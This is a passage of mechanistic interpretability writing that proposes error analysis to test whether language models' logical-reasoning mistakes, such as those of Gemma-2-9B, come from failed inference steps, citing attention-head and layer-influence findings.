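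Mistakes can also support the inference account. If a model applies the right rule but misreads a fact, its errors should depend on the facts, regardless of which names the prompt repeats. Hong and colleagues left error analysis to future work, but they did find a head in Gemma-2-9B that responds to truth values. It usually attends to the correct fact when the question concerns the one-premise rule, but does so inconsistently for the "or" rule. They left it out of the circuit because it had little effect in their main experiment. If this head attended to the wrong fact on the same problems that the model got wrong, and redirecting its attention corrected the answers, that would suggest those errors were failures in a step of inference.

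This kind of analysis has to include the problems that a model fails, which Chen, Yan and colleagues left out. On the solved problems, the influence of the stated facts in late layers had an average correlation of 0.45 with the difficulty of the problem type. Measuring this influence on the failed problems too would help show whether a model whose answer doesn't reflect a changed fact has lost that information or still has it but doesn't use it.
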